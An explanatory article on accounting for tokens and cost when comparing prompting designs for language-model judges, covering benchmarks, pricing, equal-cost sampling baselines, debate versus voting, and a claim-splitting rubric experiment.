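# Fair compute and token accounting when comparing prompting methods for language-model judges

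## How language-model judges work and what they cost to run

A language-model judge is a language model prompted to score, label or rank answers, usually ones written by other language models. When no simple program can check an answer, developers use judges to compare chatbots, pick the best of several drafts, filter training data or supply the reward signal for training a new model. People can do the same work, but they are slower and more expensive. A judge design consists of the prompt, the number of calls to the model and the rule that turns the outputs into a verdict. Many new designs use more compute than the ones they replace, so it is often hard to tell whether a better result came from a better idea or from the extra compute.

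*From Generation to Judgment*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), describes a judge as a function that takes one or more candidate answers and returns a result. Given a single answer, the judge typically returns a score, such as 7 out of 10, or a label, such as "correct" or "harmful". Given two, it chooses between them, sometimes with the option of a tie. Given a longer list, it ranks the answers or picks a winner. The format affects the number of calls and input tokens. Scoring four answers separately takes four calls, each of which repeats the instructions and the question, while picking the best of the four takes one call that includes them once.

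### Measuring a judge's accuracy

Researchers test a judge by running it on items whose correct verdicts they know and counting how often its verdicts match. The known verdicts come from either human raters or an objective check. *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (Salinas, Swelam and Hutter, 2025) uses human raters. It measures human agreement, the share of answer pairs on which the judge and the person gave the same verdict out of three (first answer, second answer, tie). On the paper's main test set, random verdicts scored 33% and a rule that always picked the longer answer scored 42%. The best judge in that comparison reached 50%, which is low in absolute terms but above both baselines.

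Three benchmarks recur in the literature on judges:

- RewardBench, from Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, pairs each prompt with one better and one worse answer, and counts a win when the better one gets the higher score, so guessing yields 50%.
- RewardBench 2, from Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, has 1,865 harder prompts in six domains, most of them with one correct answer among four, so guessing yields 25%.
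- JudgeBench, from Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, has 350 pairs of answers to difficult questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, where one answer is objectively right and the other contains a subtle error.

Judges tend to favour an answer because of its position, so Tan and colleagues run every pair twice, swapping the order the second time, which doubles the number of calls. They mark contradictory verdicts as wrong, so a judge that always picked the first answer would score zero, and one that tossed a coin each time would be right in both orders on only a quarter of the pairs.

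On RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues tested prompted judges in two formats, picking the best of four answers and rating each answer alone, and reported the better result for each model. Two scores in their results may therefore come from different numbers of calls. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) uses a single format, in which the judge sees four shuffled answers and chooses one. It leaves out the "Ties" domain, where several answers can be correct, and uses 500 of the remaining 1,763 prompts to develop the method and the other 1,263 to test it. It reports accuracy averaged over three runs, which makes the measurement less noisy but doesn't change the judge, since no run influences another run's verdict.

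### Ways of elaborating the prompt

The simplest judge prompt contains a question, one or more answers and a request for a verdict. Researchers have extended this prompt, and each extension adds input tokens (the units of text the model reads in a call), output tokens (the units it writes) or both.

| Addition | Input tokens | Output tokens | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric (a list of criteria) | More | More if the judge comments on each criterion | Same |
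| Worked examples of good verdicts | More | Same | Same |
| Reference answer | More | More if the judge writes the reference itself | Same, or one extra to write it |
| Written reasoning before the verdict | Same | More | Same |
| Splitting the answer into claims | More, often with repeated reading | More: a list of claims and a verdict on each | Often one to split, then one per claim |
| Both answer orders | Double | About double | Double |
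| Repeated sampling, *n* times | *n* times | About *n* times | *n* times |
| Critique of a first verdict | More: the critic reads the verdict | More | At least one extra |
| Debate between model instances | More with every turn | More with every turn | One per turn, often one more to decide |
| Panel of *m* different models | About *m* times | About *m* times | *m* times, at *m* different prices |

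Repeated sampling, the simplest of these methods, runs one prompt several times and takes the majority verdict or the mean score. The majority-vote version is also called self-consistency. Repeated sampling works only if the outputs vary from run to run. Because it requires no new idea about judging, it is a natural baseline for the other methods. Any design that uses as much compute as five runs of a simple prompt should do better than those five runs combined.

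When each speaker in a debate reads everything said so far, the number of input tokens grows faster than the number of turns. A debate of six turns at 200 tokens each uses 3,000 input tokens to re-read earlier turns, on top of six readings of the original prompt. Tan and colleagues note that judges built from several models can outperform a single one but use significantly more computation.

### Token classes and the cost of a call

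A token is a fragment of text. In English, it is about four characters or three quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them*. Different models split text into tokens differently, so the same judge prompt has a different token count on different models. OpenAI also counts the formatting that marks message roles and boundaries, so the input is slightly longer than what the user typed.

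Two further classes of token cause most of the accounting errors. Reasoning tokens are text that a model generates before its answer. OpenAI hides them but bills them as output, and says a call can use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands. Anthropic shows at most a summary of the reasoning and bills the same amount whether or not the summary appears. A cost estimate based only on the visible verdict can therefore be too low by a factor of a hundred. Cached input is repeated prompt text, typically the instructions and examples that open every call, which the provider has already processed and bills at a lower rate.

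The cost of judging one item is then a sum over all the calls that the item needed:

cost = Σ over calls (uncached input × input price + cache writes × write price + cached input × cached price + output × output price)

Output tokens here include reasoning tokens. OpenAI describes the same rule, applying a rate to each token category and adding the amounts. Some providers charge extra for a cache write, which stores a repeated passage for the first time.

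A judge that compares two answers might run on GPT-6.2 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5. OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Anthropic's *Pricing* listed the same rates for both models in November 2026: $2 per million input tokens, $10 per million output tokens and $0.10 per million cached input tokens. If the instructions, rubric and examples take up 2,000 tokens, the question 100 and each answer 350, the input is 2,800 tokens. The output in this example is 300 tokens, with 280 for reasoning and 20 for the verdict.

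| Class | Without caching | With the 2,000 shared tokens cached |
|---|---|---|
| Uncached input | 2,800 × $2 / 1,000,000 = $0.0056 | 800 × $2 / 1,000,000 = $0.0016 |
| Cached input | none | 2,000 × $0.10 / 1,000,000 = $0.0002 |
| Output | 300 × $10 / 1,000,000 = $0.0030 | $0.0030 |
| Total | $0.0086 | $0.0048 |

The first call of a cached series costs $0.0096, slightly more than an uncached call, because both providers charge $2.50 per million tokens for the shortest cache write. Judging all 350 JudgeBench pairs in both orders would take 700 calls and cost about $6 without caching. If the model had reasoned for 3,000 tokens instead of 280, an uncached call would cost $0.0358, more than four times as much, even though the prompt and the visible 20-token verdict would be the same.

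Caching reduces the cost of repeated sampling unusually well because every run's prompt contains the same answers to be judged as well as the same instructions. Five uncached runs of the example call cost $0.043. If the first run stores the whole prompt and the other four read it from the cache, the total falls to about $0.023. A comparison that charges full price each time the prompt is reread therefore overstates the cost of this simple baseline.

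Real tasks can cost much more. *Magis-Bench* (2026) used four frontier models to grade answers to 74 questions from Brazilian examinations for court judges. Each grader cost between $4.43 and $5.91 per model graded, or six to eight cents a question. Using all four to grade 23 models would have cost between $440 and $510.

All of these figures should come from logs. Every response from the large providers includes a usage record, and the reasoning count is a sub-field of the output count, called `reasoning_tokens` at OpenAI and `thinking_tokens` at Anthropic, as Anthropic's *Extended thinking* explains. The providers count cached input differently, so a script written for one will miscalculate the other's bill. OpenAI includes cached tokens in the reported input total, according to a reply in the developer forum thread *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens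 counted*. Anthropic reports them separately. One sample record in its price documentation lists 105 input tokens and 7,123 tokens read from the cache.

Token use should be taken from the log rather than inferred from the cap on output. Models stop early on easy items, so the cap overstates how many tokens they used. They can also reach the cap while still reasoning, and OpenAI warns that the user may then pay for the input and reasoning without receiving a visible answer. The realised cost, meaning what a design actually used per item, should include these failed calls and any retries.

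### What each unit of cost leaves out

Papers report usage in several units, and a design can use little by one measure and a lot by another. Output tokens are the easiest to count, but counting only them most favors designs that rely on long inputs. By that measure, a prompt with fifty worked examples uses no more than a prompt with none. Total tokens include the input but weight input and output tokens equally. In the uncached example above, input made up 90% of the tokens but 65% of the cost. With caching, its share of the cost fell to 38%.

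Token counts of either kind are also a poor measure for comparing different models. At Anthropic's standard rates, a million output tokens cost $0.50 on Claude Haiku 5.5, for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, and $40 on Claude Fable 5.2. Counting arithmetic operations gives a closer measure of the underlying work. A common approximation for models that use all their parameters on every token is two operations per parameter per token, so a model with 70 billion parameters does about nine times the work per token of one with 8 billion. This measure doesn't depend on prices, but it requires the number of parameters, which the makers of most closed models do not publish. It also ignores the extra time that output keeps hardware busy, because a model can read a prompt's tokens in parallel but must write its output one token after another.

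Dollar cost combines every token class and every model in one number, and it matters most to whoever pays the bill. It is also the least stable measure. Output cost five times as much as input on GPT-6.2 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, but six to eight times as much on some of Google's other models. Cached input cost a twentieth of the normal rate on the first two, and a tenth plus an hourly storage fee on Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google has announced that Gemini 3.8 Flash prices will double on January 1, 2027. Doubling every rate doesn't change which of two designs is cheaper on that model, but it can change whether a judge on that model is cheaper than a judge on another. If the ratio between input and output prices changes, the order can reverse even on a single model. Token counts by class therefore stay useful longer than dollar totals, because readers can apply new prices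 to them.

Elapsed time matters to a user who is waiting, and it can rank methods differently from other measures. Twenty samples sent at once take about as long as the slowest of them, whereas a critique has to wait for the verdict it criticises. Elapsed time is almost useless as a measure of the resources used. Providers also charge for speed. On GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI takes 40% off eligible background requests that can wait up to eight hours and charges three times the standard rate for its fastest service, so the price of identical tokens can differ fivefold. Two designs compared on price should at least run at the same service level.

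### Separating the idea from the spending

Suppose a new judge design adds a critique step, uses four times the tokens of the old prompt and gains three points of accuracy. The experiment cannot show whether the critique or the extra computation caused the gain, because both changed at once. Comparisons often involve even more changes. Salinas and colleagues point out that Alpaca-Eval and Arena-Hard, two widely used automatic rankings of chatbots, differ in judge model, prompt, scoring scale and question set. They tested 4,480 combinations of model, prompt and settings on a common set of questions, and plotted agreement with humans against cost per verdict. Prompts mattered a good deal even with the model held fixed, and averaging over both answer orders helped. Asking the judge to explain itself or to write its own answer first hurt, although it added output tokens. Those were open-weight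 models from before built-in reasoning became common, so the result may not carry over to current ones, but it shows that using more tokens does not always help. Salinas and colleagues observe that the money spent on written reasoning may be better spent on a stronger model. A fair test of the critique step would give the old prompt the same budget, for instance as repeated samples, and check whether the three-point gain remains.

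## Reasoning methods against repeated sampling at equal token cost

Researchers first ran this kind of test on problem-solving methods, several of which were later adapted for judges. In one such method, debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, repeated an early debate experiment with GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Three copies debating for two rounds produced nine answers per question and got 83.0% right. A majority vote over nine independent answers got 88.2%. The original experiment had compared debate with a vote over only three answers, which made debate look slightly better than voting. In the rerun, the three-answer vote got 82.5%.

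### A shared cap on queries and tokens

In *Reasoning in Token Economies*, Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) turned the objection into a general rule that a strategy is effective only if it beats a baseline with an equivalent budget. They tested seven strategies and allowed each question at most 20 queries or 10,000 tokens, counting input and output together. Within that cap, voting used 20 samples. Debate used six copies of the model for three rounds, or 18 queries. Reflexion, in which the model reflects on a failed attempt and tries again, used ten attempts and nine reflections. On five datasets of mathematics, commonsense and multi-step factual questions, voting usually matched or beat both debate and Reflexion.

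The first round of a six-copy debate consists of six independent samples, so debate and voting have the same accuracy up to the sixth query. After that, voting kept improving while debate levelled off. Wang and colleagues found that the debaters' answers became less varied with each round, which makes voting over them less useful. Reflexion beat voting by a wide margin when an oracle identified the correct attempts, but in normal use the model has to judge its own attempts. GPT-4 accepted 99.2% of its correct GSM8K answers but identified only 15.6% of its wrong ones as wrong.

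The one clear exception was Tree of Thoughts, which searches over partial solutions and prunes them using the model's own ratings. On a puzzle that asks for four numbers to be combined into 24, it beat voting when both used GPT-4 but lost when both used GPT-3.5. With GPT-4, voting stopped improving early as the budget grew. Voting can only return answers that the simple prompt already produces fairly often, so extra structure can help more when the simple prompt rarely produces the right answer.

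The study used 100 questions per dataset and reported no confidence intervals, so many of its smaller differences could be noise. Methods that share a token cap can also use very different numbers of tokens. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) gave a three-sample vote and a two-copy debate the same cap of 960 output tokens. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the vote used a median of 26 to 117 tokens, depending on the model, and the debate used 422 to 518. Debate won by 3.4 points with one of the two models, but used several times as many tokens. Hu and colleagues therefore call their limit a "ceiling" rather than a "budget".

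Methods given the same requested reasoning budget can produce different amounts of visible reasoning. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) found that the visible reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 models levelled off well below the requested budget in a single call. Splitting the same budget over several calls produced more visible reasoning.

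### The baseline curve from one pool of samples

Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, reran the comparison based on the output tokens each method actually used. The count covered all of a method's calls, including critiques and other text that never reached the final answer. The experiment tested open Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 150 questions from each of two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH-500, a harder set of competition problems. No method saw the correct answers.

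| Method | What the model does | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Writes out its steps, then answers | 1 |
| Plan-and-Solve | Writes a plan, then follows it | 1 |
| Self-Refine | Criticises and rewrites its answer three times | 7 |
| Reflexion | Judges its answer and, if it finds it wrong, reflects and retries, up to three times | 1 to 10 |
| Forced Reflexion | Reflects and retries three times regardless | 7 |
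| Best-of-N | Writes eight answers and picks the best | 9 |
| Debate | Three copies answer, then revise twice | 9 |

Repeated sampling can use any number of samples, so the baseline is a curve of accuracy against cost. Mirzaei built the whole curve from a single pool:

1. Draw 16 independent answers to each question and record the length of each.
2. Pick *N* of the 16 at random, take the most common answer, and note whether it is right and how many tokens those *N* answers used.
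3. Repeat this 200 times and average, for *N* = 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12 and 16.
4. Average over the questions, which gives one point of cost and accuracy for each *N*.

A random subset of independent answers is equivalent to a fresh batch of the same size, so the baseline doesn't need a separate run for every *N*. The right-hand end of the curve is less reliable than the middle because there is only one way to pick 16 answers out of 16, which leaves that point resting on a single batch of answers per question.

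A method's average cost *c* usually falls between two points on the curve, (*c*₁, *a*₁) and (*c*₂, *a*₂). The equal-cost baseline is then the height of the straight line between them:

baseline accuracy = *a*₁ + (*a*₂ − *a*₁) × (*c* − *c*₁) / (*c*₂ − *c*₁)

On MATH-500, Self-Refine with the 7B model used 2,627 tokens per question and got 66.7% right. One sampled answer used about 536 tokens, so Self-Refine used as many tokens as about 4.9 samples. That is 45% of the way from four samples (about 2,145 tokens) to six (about 3,217). Linear interpolation between the voting accuracies at those two points gives a baseline of 73.0%, which is 6.3 points above Self-Refine. Voting over six answers on a random 45% of the questions and over four on the rest would achieve this baseline accuracy in expectation, with the same expected token use.

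This comparison is stricter than a shared cap because each method's baseline uses exactly as many tokens as the method did. The baseline for a method that stops early is one or two samples, and the baseline for one that writes 4,800 tokens is as many samples as fit in 4,800 tokens. However, the baseline is weak at low token counts. Two samples either agree or tie, and breaking the tie at random gives the same accuracy as one sample. A method that uses twice as many tokens as a simple prompt therefore has a weaker baseline than one that uses three times as many.

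### Telling a difference from noise

Mirzaei compared each method with its baseline question by question. Both tend to fail on hard questions and succeed on easy ones, so taking the difference within each question removes much of the variation. The paired bootstrap then estimates how much the average difference depends on the particular questions. It draws 150 questions at random from the original 150, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average difference. It does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. With 150 questions, the design could typically detect differences of five to six points or more, but it might miss smaller real ones.

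Running many tests also raises the chance of a false positive. If seven methods were all exactly as good as their baselines and the tests were independent, there would be about a 30% chance that at least one looked significant at the 5% level. The Holm correction compensates by sorting the p-values, multiplying the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on. For example, chain of thought with the 3B model on MATH-500 beat a single random sample by 5.7 points, with an interval from 0.4 to 11.1, which excludes zero. After correction for the seven tests in that setting, the p-value was 0.204, so the difference was not significant at the 5% level.

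### What the extra tokens bought

The study made 36 comparisons, seven in each of the four settings with the smaller models and four in each of the two settings with the 7B model. After correction within each setting, reasoning methods were significantly better than repeated sampling in none of the comparisons and significantly worse in ten. The other 26 were unresolved.

| Setting | Method | Output tokens | Accuracy | Baseline at equal cost | Difference (95% interval) |
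|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, MATH-500 | Best-of-N | 4,391 | 52.0% | 66.1% | −14.1 (−20.0 to −8.4) |
| 7B, MATH-500 | Forced Reflexion | 3,206 | 63.3% | 73.5% | −10.1 (−15.0 to −5.7) |
| 3B, MATH-500 | Debate | 4,814 | 64.0% | 66.4% | −2.4 (−7.7 to +2.7) |

The first two rows are also the only results that stay significant when the correction covers all 36 comparisons. Self-Refine, forced Reflexion and Best-of-N, the methods that always make the model assess or rewrite its own work, fell below the baseline in all 18 of their comparisons. Mirzaei grouped these methods after seeing the results, so the grouping describes the pattern but does not independently test it.

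Self-Refine generated about five to six times as many tokens as plain chain of thought, but its accuracy was identical in five of the six settings and 2.6 points lower in the sixth. Where accuracy was identical, the three rounds of criticism and rewriting must have either left the answers unchanged or broken as many as they fixed.

The claim that no method won depends partly on how unfinished answers are scored. Each call had a limit of 1,024 output tokens, which cut off some long MATH-500 solutions, and Mirzaei counted those as wrong. A vote needs only some of its samples to finish, so the limit hurt single answers most. On the questions that every method finished, Best-of-N with the 7B model went from 2.4 points below its baseline to 2.7 above, and Plan-and-Solve with the 3B model rose to 8.5 above. Both gains were statistically significant. These results weaken the claim that no method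 won, but the restriction removes the longer and harder questions, so it isn't clearly the better analysis.

### Choosing an answer against counting answers

Best-of-N allowed a cleaner test that was also much closer to judging. In this method, a model writes eight answers and then picks the one it judges most likely to be correct. Mirzaei compared this with choosing the most common result among the same eight answers, so only the selection rule differed.

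| Model | GSM8K, model chooses | GSM8K, counting | MATH-500, model chooses | MATH-500, counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 71.3% | 79.3% | 46.7% | 58.0% |
| 3B | 84.0% | 89.3% | 52.0% | 69.3% |
| 7B | 90.7% | 92.7% | 71.3% | 72.7% |

Majority voting beat letting the model choose an answer by 17.3 points with the 3B model on MATH-500. With the 7B model, the lead shrank to 2.0 points on GSM8K and 1.3 on MATH-500, neither significant. The gap narrowed mainly because the larger model more often chose the majority answer. On GSM8K, the 1.5B model's choice differed from the majority on 30 questions, while the 7B model's differed on only eight. In every setting, when the model's choice and the majority answer differed and exactly one was right, the model's choice was correct at most a third of the time. It would have to be correct more than half the time in those cases to beat majority voting.

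The 1.5B model also picked the first candidate about three quarters of the time. Benchmark designers swap answer orders because of this kind of position bias. The prompt asked only for the number of the best solution, which left little room for better judgments. A judge that reasons through the candidates or scores them one at a time might do better, and Mirzaei does not rule this out.

Even perfect selection among sampled answers would have limited room to improve on the majority vote. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) took majority votes over 16 answers per problem on 150 competition problems, using three open reasoning models with roughly 8 to 30 billion parameters. The vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one of the 16 answers was correct in 87.7%. They then let eight further responses override the vote if enough of them agreed on a different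 answer. More reasoning from the same model rarely changed the result. Having the model write programs and then running them worked better. When at least six of the eight programs had to agree, overrides corrected 2.6 errors per 100 cases and introduced none.

Ma and Zhang also used a stronger model to correct a weaker one's vote. The weakest model improved at some thresholds, but a plain vote over the stronger model's eight responses scored even higher, without the weaker model's 16 responses. An equal-cost baseline that uses only the original model can leave out this option.

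### Input tokens and a loop that never ran

Mirzaei's main comparison counted only output tokens, which favors Best-of-N because the model must reread all eight solutions to choose one. Best-of-N read 1.25 to 1.42 input tokens for each token it wrote, against 0.22 to 0.37 for repeated sampling. When Mirzaei counted both input and output tokens, Best-of-N's deficit grew in every setting, for instance from 14.1 to 16.8 points with the 3B model on MATH-500. At 7B, the deficit was still too small to distinguish from zero.

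The size of this effect depends on the price of input tokens. In that 3B setting, Best-of-N used as many output tokens as about eight samples. If input and output tokens count equally, its budget would cover at least 13 samples. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, as on GPT-6.2 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, it would cover between nine and ten. Caching would raise that number somewhat.

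Reflexion raised a different accounting problem because, as originally described, it retries only when the model judges its own answer wrong. The 1.5B model judged all its answers right on both benchmarks, so it never retried, and the method amounted to a single chain of thought plus a one-line self-assessment. On GSM8K it scored 74.0% with 323 tokens and looked like one of the better designs, although its 3.9-point lead over its baseline was not significant. When Mirzaei forced the retries, token use rose to 1,197 and accuracy fell to 71.3%, five points below the baseline for that number of tokens.

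With the 3B model, the same code retried on 23% of GSM8K questions and 69% of MATH-500 questions. Final accuracy alone would not have shown this, so a comparison involving an optional step should report how often that step ran. The same applies to a judge prompt whose critique step may leave every verdict unchanged.

### Debate against voting

In Mirzaei's experiment, debate scored 2.3 to 5.6 points below repeated sampling, but none of the differences were significant. The experiment tested debate only on the two smaller models. Other researchers have examined debate more closely.

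Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, give a mathematical reason to expect little from it. In their model, each copy holds a tally of marks spread over the possible answers, and it answers by drawing one mark at random. Suppose all copies start with *A* marks, of which a share *p* is on the right answer. A copy that reads *n* answers adds a mark for each, and on average *np* of those are right. Its expected new share is

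(*Ap* + *np*) / (*A* + *n*) = *p*

so the exchange leaves the average chance of a right answer where it was. Any improvement then comes from having several answers to vote on. The model assumes that copies count each other's answers without recognising which argument is better. Whether that is true is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between models and tasks.

The experiments mostly agreed with the theory. Voting on five copies' first answers averaged 76.9% over seven tasks with a 7B Qwen model, while the best debate variant averaged 73.8% after further rounds. One task, labelling which responses people prefer, was close to judging. On that task, debate reached 54.0% with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 49.7% for voting, but debate used up to 30 answers and voting used five. No method exceeded 54%, so the results on this task are weak evidence about competent judges.

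Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, compared debate with voting at an equal number of answers. For each of 23 open models, three copies debated for three rounds, and the vote used nine samples. Debate corrected more answers than it spoiled, which the tally model does not predict, and nearly all of the benefit came from the first exchange. Voting did as well on average and scored 2.3 points higher on commonsense questions. Both methods generated about the same number of tokens, but debate used 3.4 times as many in total because each copy repeatedly took the others' answers as input.

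Long transcripts can also distort accuracy measurements. Some of Ferreira and colleagues' debates had silently overflowed the models' context windows, the limit on how much text a model can handle at once. Correcting this moved debate from 1.8 points behind voting to level with it. In Mirzaei's study, 151 Best-of-N requests failed because eight long solutions did not fit in the context window. The remaining questions were much easier, with chain of thought scoring 67.9% on them and 47.3% on the full set. Dropping failed calls from a log can therefore change the measured accuracy as well as the cost.

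Token counts become large with reasoning models. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports that debate among copies of an 8B reasoning model used 22,346 tokens per item on hard arithmetic word problems, compared with 1,811 for a single copy. Accuracy fell from 73.0% before the debate to 72.0% after it. One longer chain of reasoning is another simple way to use the same budget. Tran and Kiela gave a single call and several multi-agent designs, including debate, equal reasoning budgets on multi-step factual questions. The single call was best or statistically tied for best at every budget above the smallest, which was 100 tokens.

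Some comparisons favour debate. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) estimated computing time, including the time to move model weights through memory, for Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 difficult multiple-choice questions. Within about 20 times the computing time of one chain of thought, voting peaked at 68.7%, debate at 70.0%, and mixture-of-agents, in which successive layers of model copies read and combine earlier drafts, at 71.4%. These are each method's best scores, from 34 configurations across all the methods, and the sampling error of a single score near 70% is about 1.4 points on 1,000 questions. Debate's 1.3-point lead over voting could easily be chance, though the 2.7-point lead of mixture-of-agents is more persuasive. *MADIAVE* (2025), which used GPT-4o to extract attributes that the input implied but did not state, also found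 a small advantage for debate at ten calls each. It matched calls and not tokens, so debate could read and write more tokens.

| Comparison | Held equal | Voting | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, GPT-3.5 on GSM8K | Nine answers | 88.2% | 83.0% |
| Ferreira and colleagues, 23 models, four tasks | Nine answers | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Mirzaei, 3B model on MATH-500 | Output tokens | 66.4% | 64.0% |
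| Hu and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B on MuSiQue | Ceiling on output tokens | 40.3% | 43.7% |
| Wunderlich and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B | Range of estimated computing time | 68.7% | 70.0% |
| MADIAVE, GPT-4o | Ten calls | 86.7% | 87.9% |

Two of debate's three wins in the table come from comparisons that allowed it to use more tokens. Overall, the evidence suggests that debate beats voting by at most a point or two and does clearly worse on some mathematics problems. There is less evidence about judges specifically. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had three small judges decide whether a solution was correct, then criticise and refine their verdicts for up to five rounds. Debate lowered accuracy in every configuration they tried. The judges had a reference answer to compare against, which makes the task easier than most judging.

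### From solving problems to giving verdicts

Mirzaei tested small models on mathematics problems, with one run per method and one wording of each prompt. The bootstrap measures variation between questions but not between runs, so the intervals for methods that sample at random are somewhat too narrow. These models are far weaker than current frontier judges, and a model that recognises its own errors more reliably could make better use of a critique. Mathematics also leaves little for a critique to improve, since the final answer is either right or wrong, whereas Self-Refine was largely intended for open-ended writing.

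Repeated sampling may be a weaker baseline for judges than for mathematics problems. Wrong answers to a mathematics problem tend to scatter, so the right one can win a vote with 40% of the samples. A judge choosing between two answers has only one possible wrong verdict, so the right one needs more than half the votes. A majority vote over five runs raises accuracy from 60% to 68% on an item the judge usually gets right, but lowers it from 40% to 32% on one it usually gets wrong. On a benchmark with equal numbers of these two kinds of item, accuracy would stay at 50%.

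Repeated sampling can also fail to help when problems are hard. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting reduced small models' accuracy on most of the hard science problems it examined, because the most likely answer was wrong and more samples made it more likely to win the vote. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tested seven ways of weighting votes by the model's confidence, in 280 combinations of method, dataset and model, and none significantly beat a plain majority vote after correction. A new judge design that beats repeated sampling may therefore have beaten a baseline that barely improves on a single call, which is a reason to report single-call accuracy as well.

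Repeated sampling, the baseline, can also be made to use less compute. In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) used signals from a small model's first answer to decide whether to sample further, which cut compute by 36% to 79% compared with voting on every question. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* tried two signals, agreement among a few samples and the model's token-level uncertainty, but neither could identify the hard problems worth voting on. The compute that selective sampling would save for a judge probably depends on how many easy items the benchmark contains.

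## Splitting answers into claims against a single matched rubric

Many judge prompts for factual answers ask the model to break an answer into separate claims, check each claim against a reference answer and combine the checks into a verdict. A short claim should be easier to check than a whole paragraph. The simpler alternative is a holistic rubric, a list of criteria that the judge applies to the answer as a whole. Comparing the two can easily mislead if the claim-splitting prompt is long and careful and the holistic prompt is a single line. A 2026 experiment avoided this by using equally detailed prompts for both approaches and recording the tokens each one used.

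### Four designs with one call each

The judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and had to label the candidate "supported", "partially supported" or "unsupported". All four designs used a single call.

| Design | What the prompt asks for | What the judge writes besides the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate-splitting | Break the candidate into claims and check each against the reference | All claims, supported claims, unsupported claims |
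| Holistic rubric | Judge correctness, completeness, unsupported detail and robustness to style, without splitting | A summary of the evidence, unsupported or missing points |
| Reference-splitting | Break the reference into claims and check whether the candidate covers each | All claims, covered claims, missing claims |
| Splitting both | Do both checks | All six lists |

Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite ran all four designs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran only candidate-splitting and the holistic rubric. The test items came from three public datasets, with 200 questions from each and two candidate answers per question, or 400 rows per dataset:

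- TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions. One candidate was the reference answer itself, and the other was a wrong answer, labelled "unsupported".
- ASQA has ambiguous questions whose full answer covers several readings. One candidate was the reference, and the other answered only the first half of the readings, which made it "partially supported".
- QAMPARI has questions with many correct answers. One candidate was the complete list, and the other was the first half of it, again "partially supported".

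The partial answers could therefore be correct in everything they included, and their label meant only that something was missing. The "supported" candidates were word-for-word copies of the reference, so a program comparing the two strings could have labelled every row correctly without using any tokens. All designs were right on 94% to 100% of the copies, and the differences between them came almost entirely from the other half of the rows.

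### Prompt-controlled and compute-matched comparisons

The experiment was prompt-controlled, meaning that the designs shared a model, inputs and comparably detailed instructions, but their token use could vary, and the author measured it. The author states that the experiment was not compute-matched. A compute-matched comparison would require the designs to actually use the same amount of compute, measured in a stated unit. Prompt control makes it less likely that a design won because its instructions were more carefully written, but the winner may still have won by using more tokens.

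The prompts were fairly closely matched. Every call had one system message and one user message, and the user message opened with the question, reference and candidate in the same layout. Each prompt asked for one JSON object that began with the verdict and a score from 1 to 5, and ended with a confidence level and a short rationale. Only the verdict counted towards accuracy.

The fields in between differed, and so did the length of the judges' outputs. On ASQA, GPT-4.1's median output was 182 tokens with candidate-splitting and 113 with the holistic rubric. On QAMPARI, where the judge had to copy out long lists for candidate-splitting, the medians were 268.5 and 117.5.

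The prompts also differed in how they treated completeness, which affects the result more directly. The holistic prompt named completeness as a criterion and asked for missing points. The main candidate-splitting prompt did neither and had no field for reporting omissions. A judge that followed it exactly would call a true but incomplete answer supported, because every claim in it was supported. Some of the gap between the two designs therefore comes from this difference in instructions and would probably exist at any budget.

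One ASQA question asks when construction started on the Sydney Harbour Bridge. The candidate answer gave the official date, 28 July 1923, but omitted the reference's second date, when work on the arch began. With Opus 4.6, candidate-splitting labelled the answer "supported", while the holistic rubric and reference-splitting labelled it "partially supported".

### Accuracy beside tokens

The table gives accuracy on the 200 rows per dataset where the candidate was not a copy of the reference.

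| Dataset | Judge | Candidate-splitting | Holistic rubric | Reference-splitting | Splitting both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | Opus 4.6 | 55.5% | 70.0% | 95.0% | 80.0% |
| ASQA | GPT-4.1 | 16.0% | 46.5% | 87.0% | 61.0% |
| ASQA | Gemini Flash Lite | 12.5% | 45.5% | 74.5% | 52.0% |
| ASQA | Sonnet 4.6 | 43.0% | 62.0% | – | – |
| QAMPARI | Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 98.5% | 99.0% | 96.5% |
| QAMPARI | GPT-4.1 | 86.5% | 99.5% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
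| QAMPARI | Gemini Flash Lite | 90.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| QAMPARI | Sonnet 4.6 | 92.5% | 99.0% | – | – |
| TruthfulQA | Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 97.0% | 96.0% |
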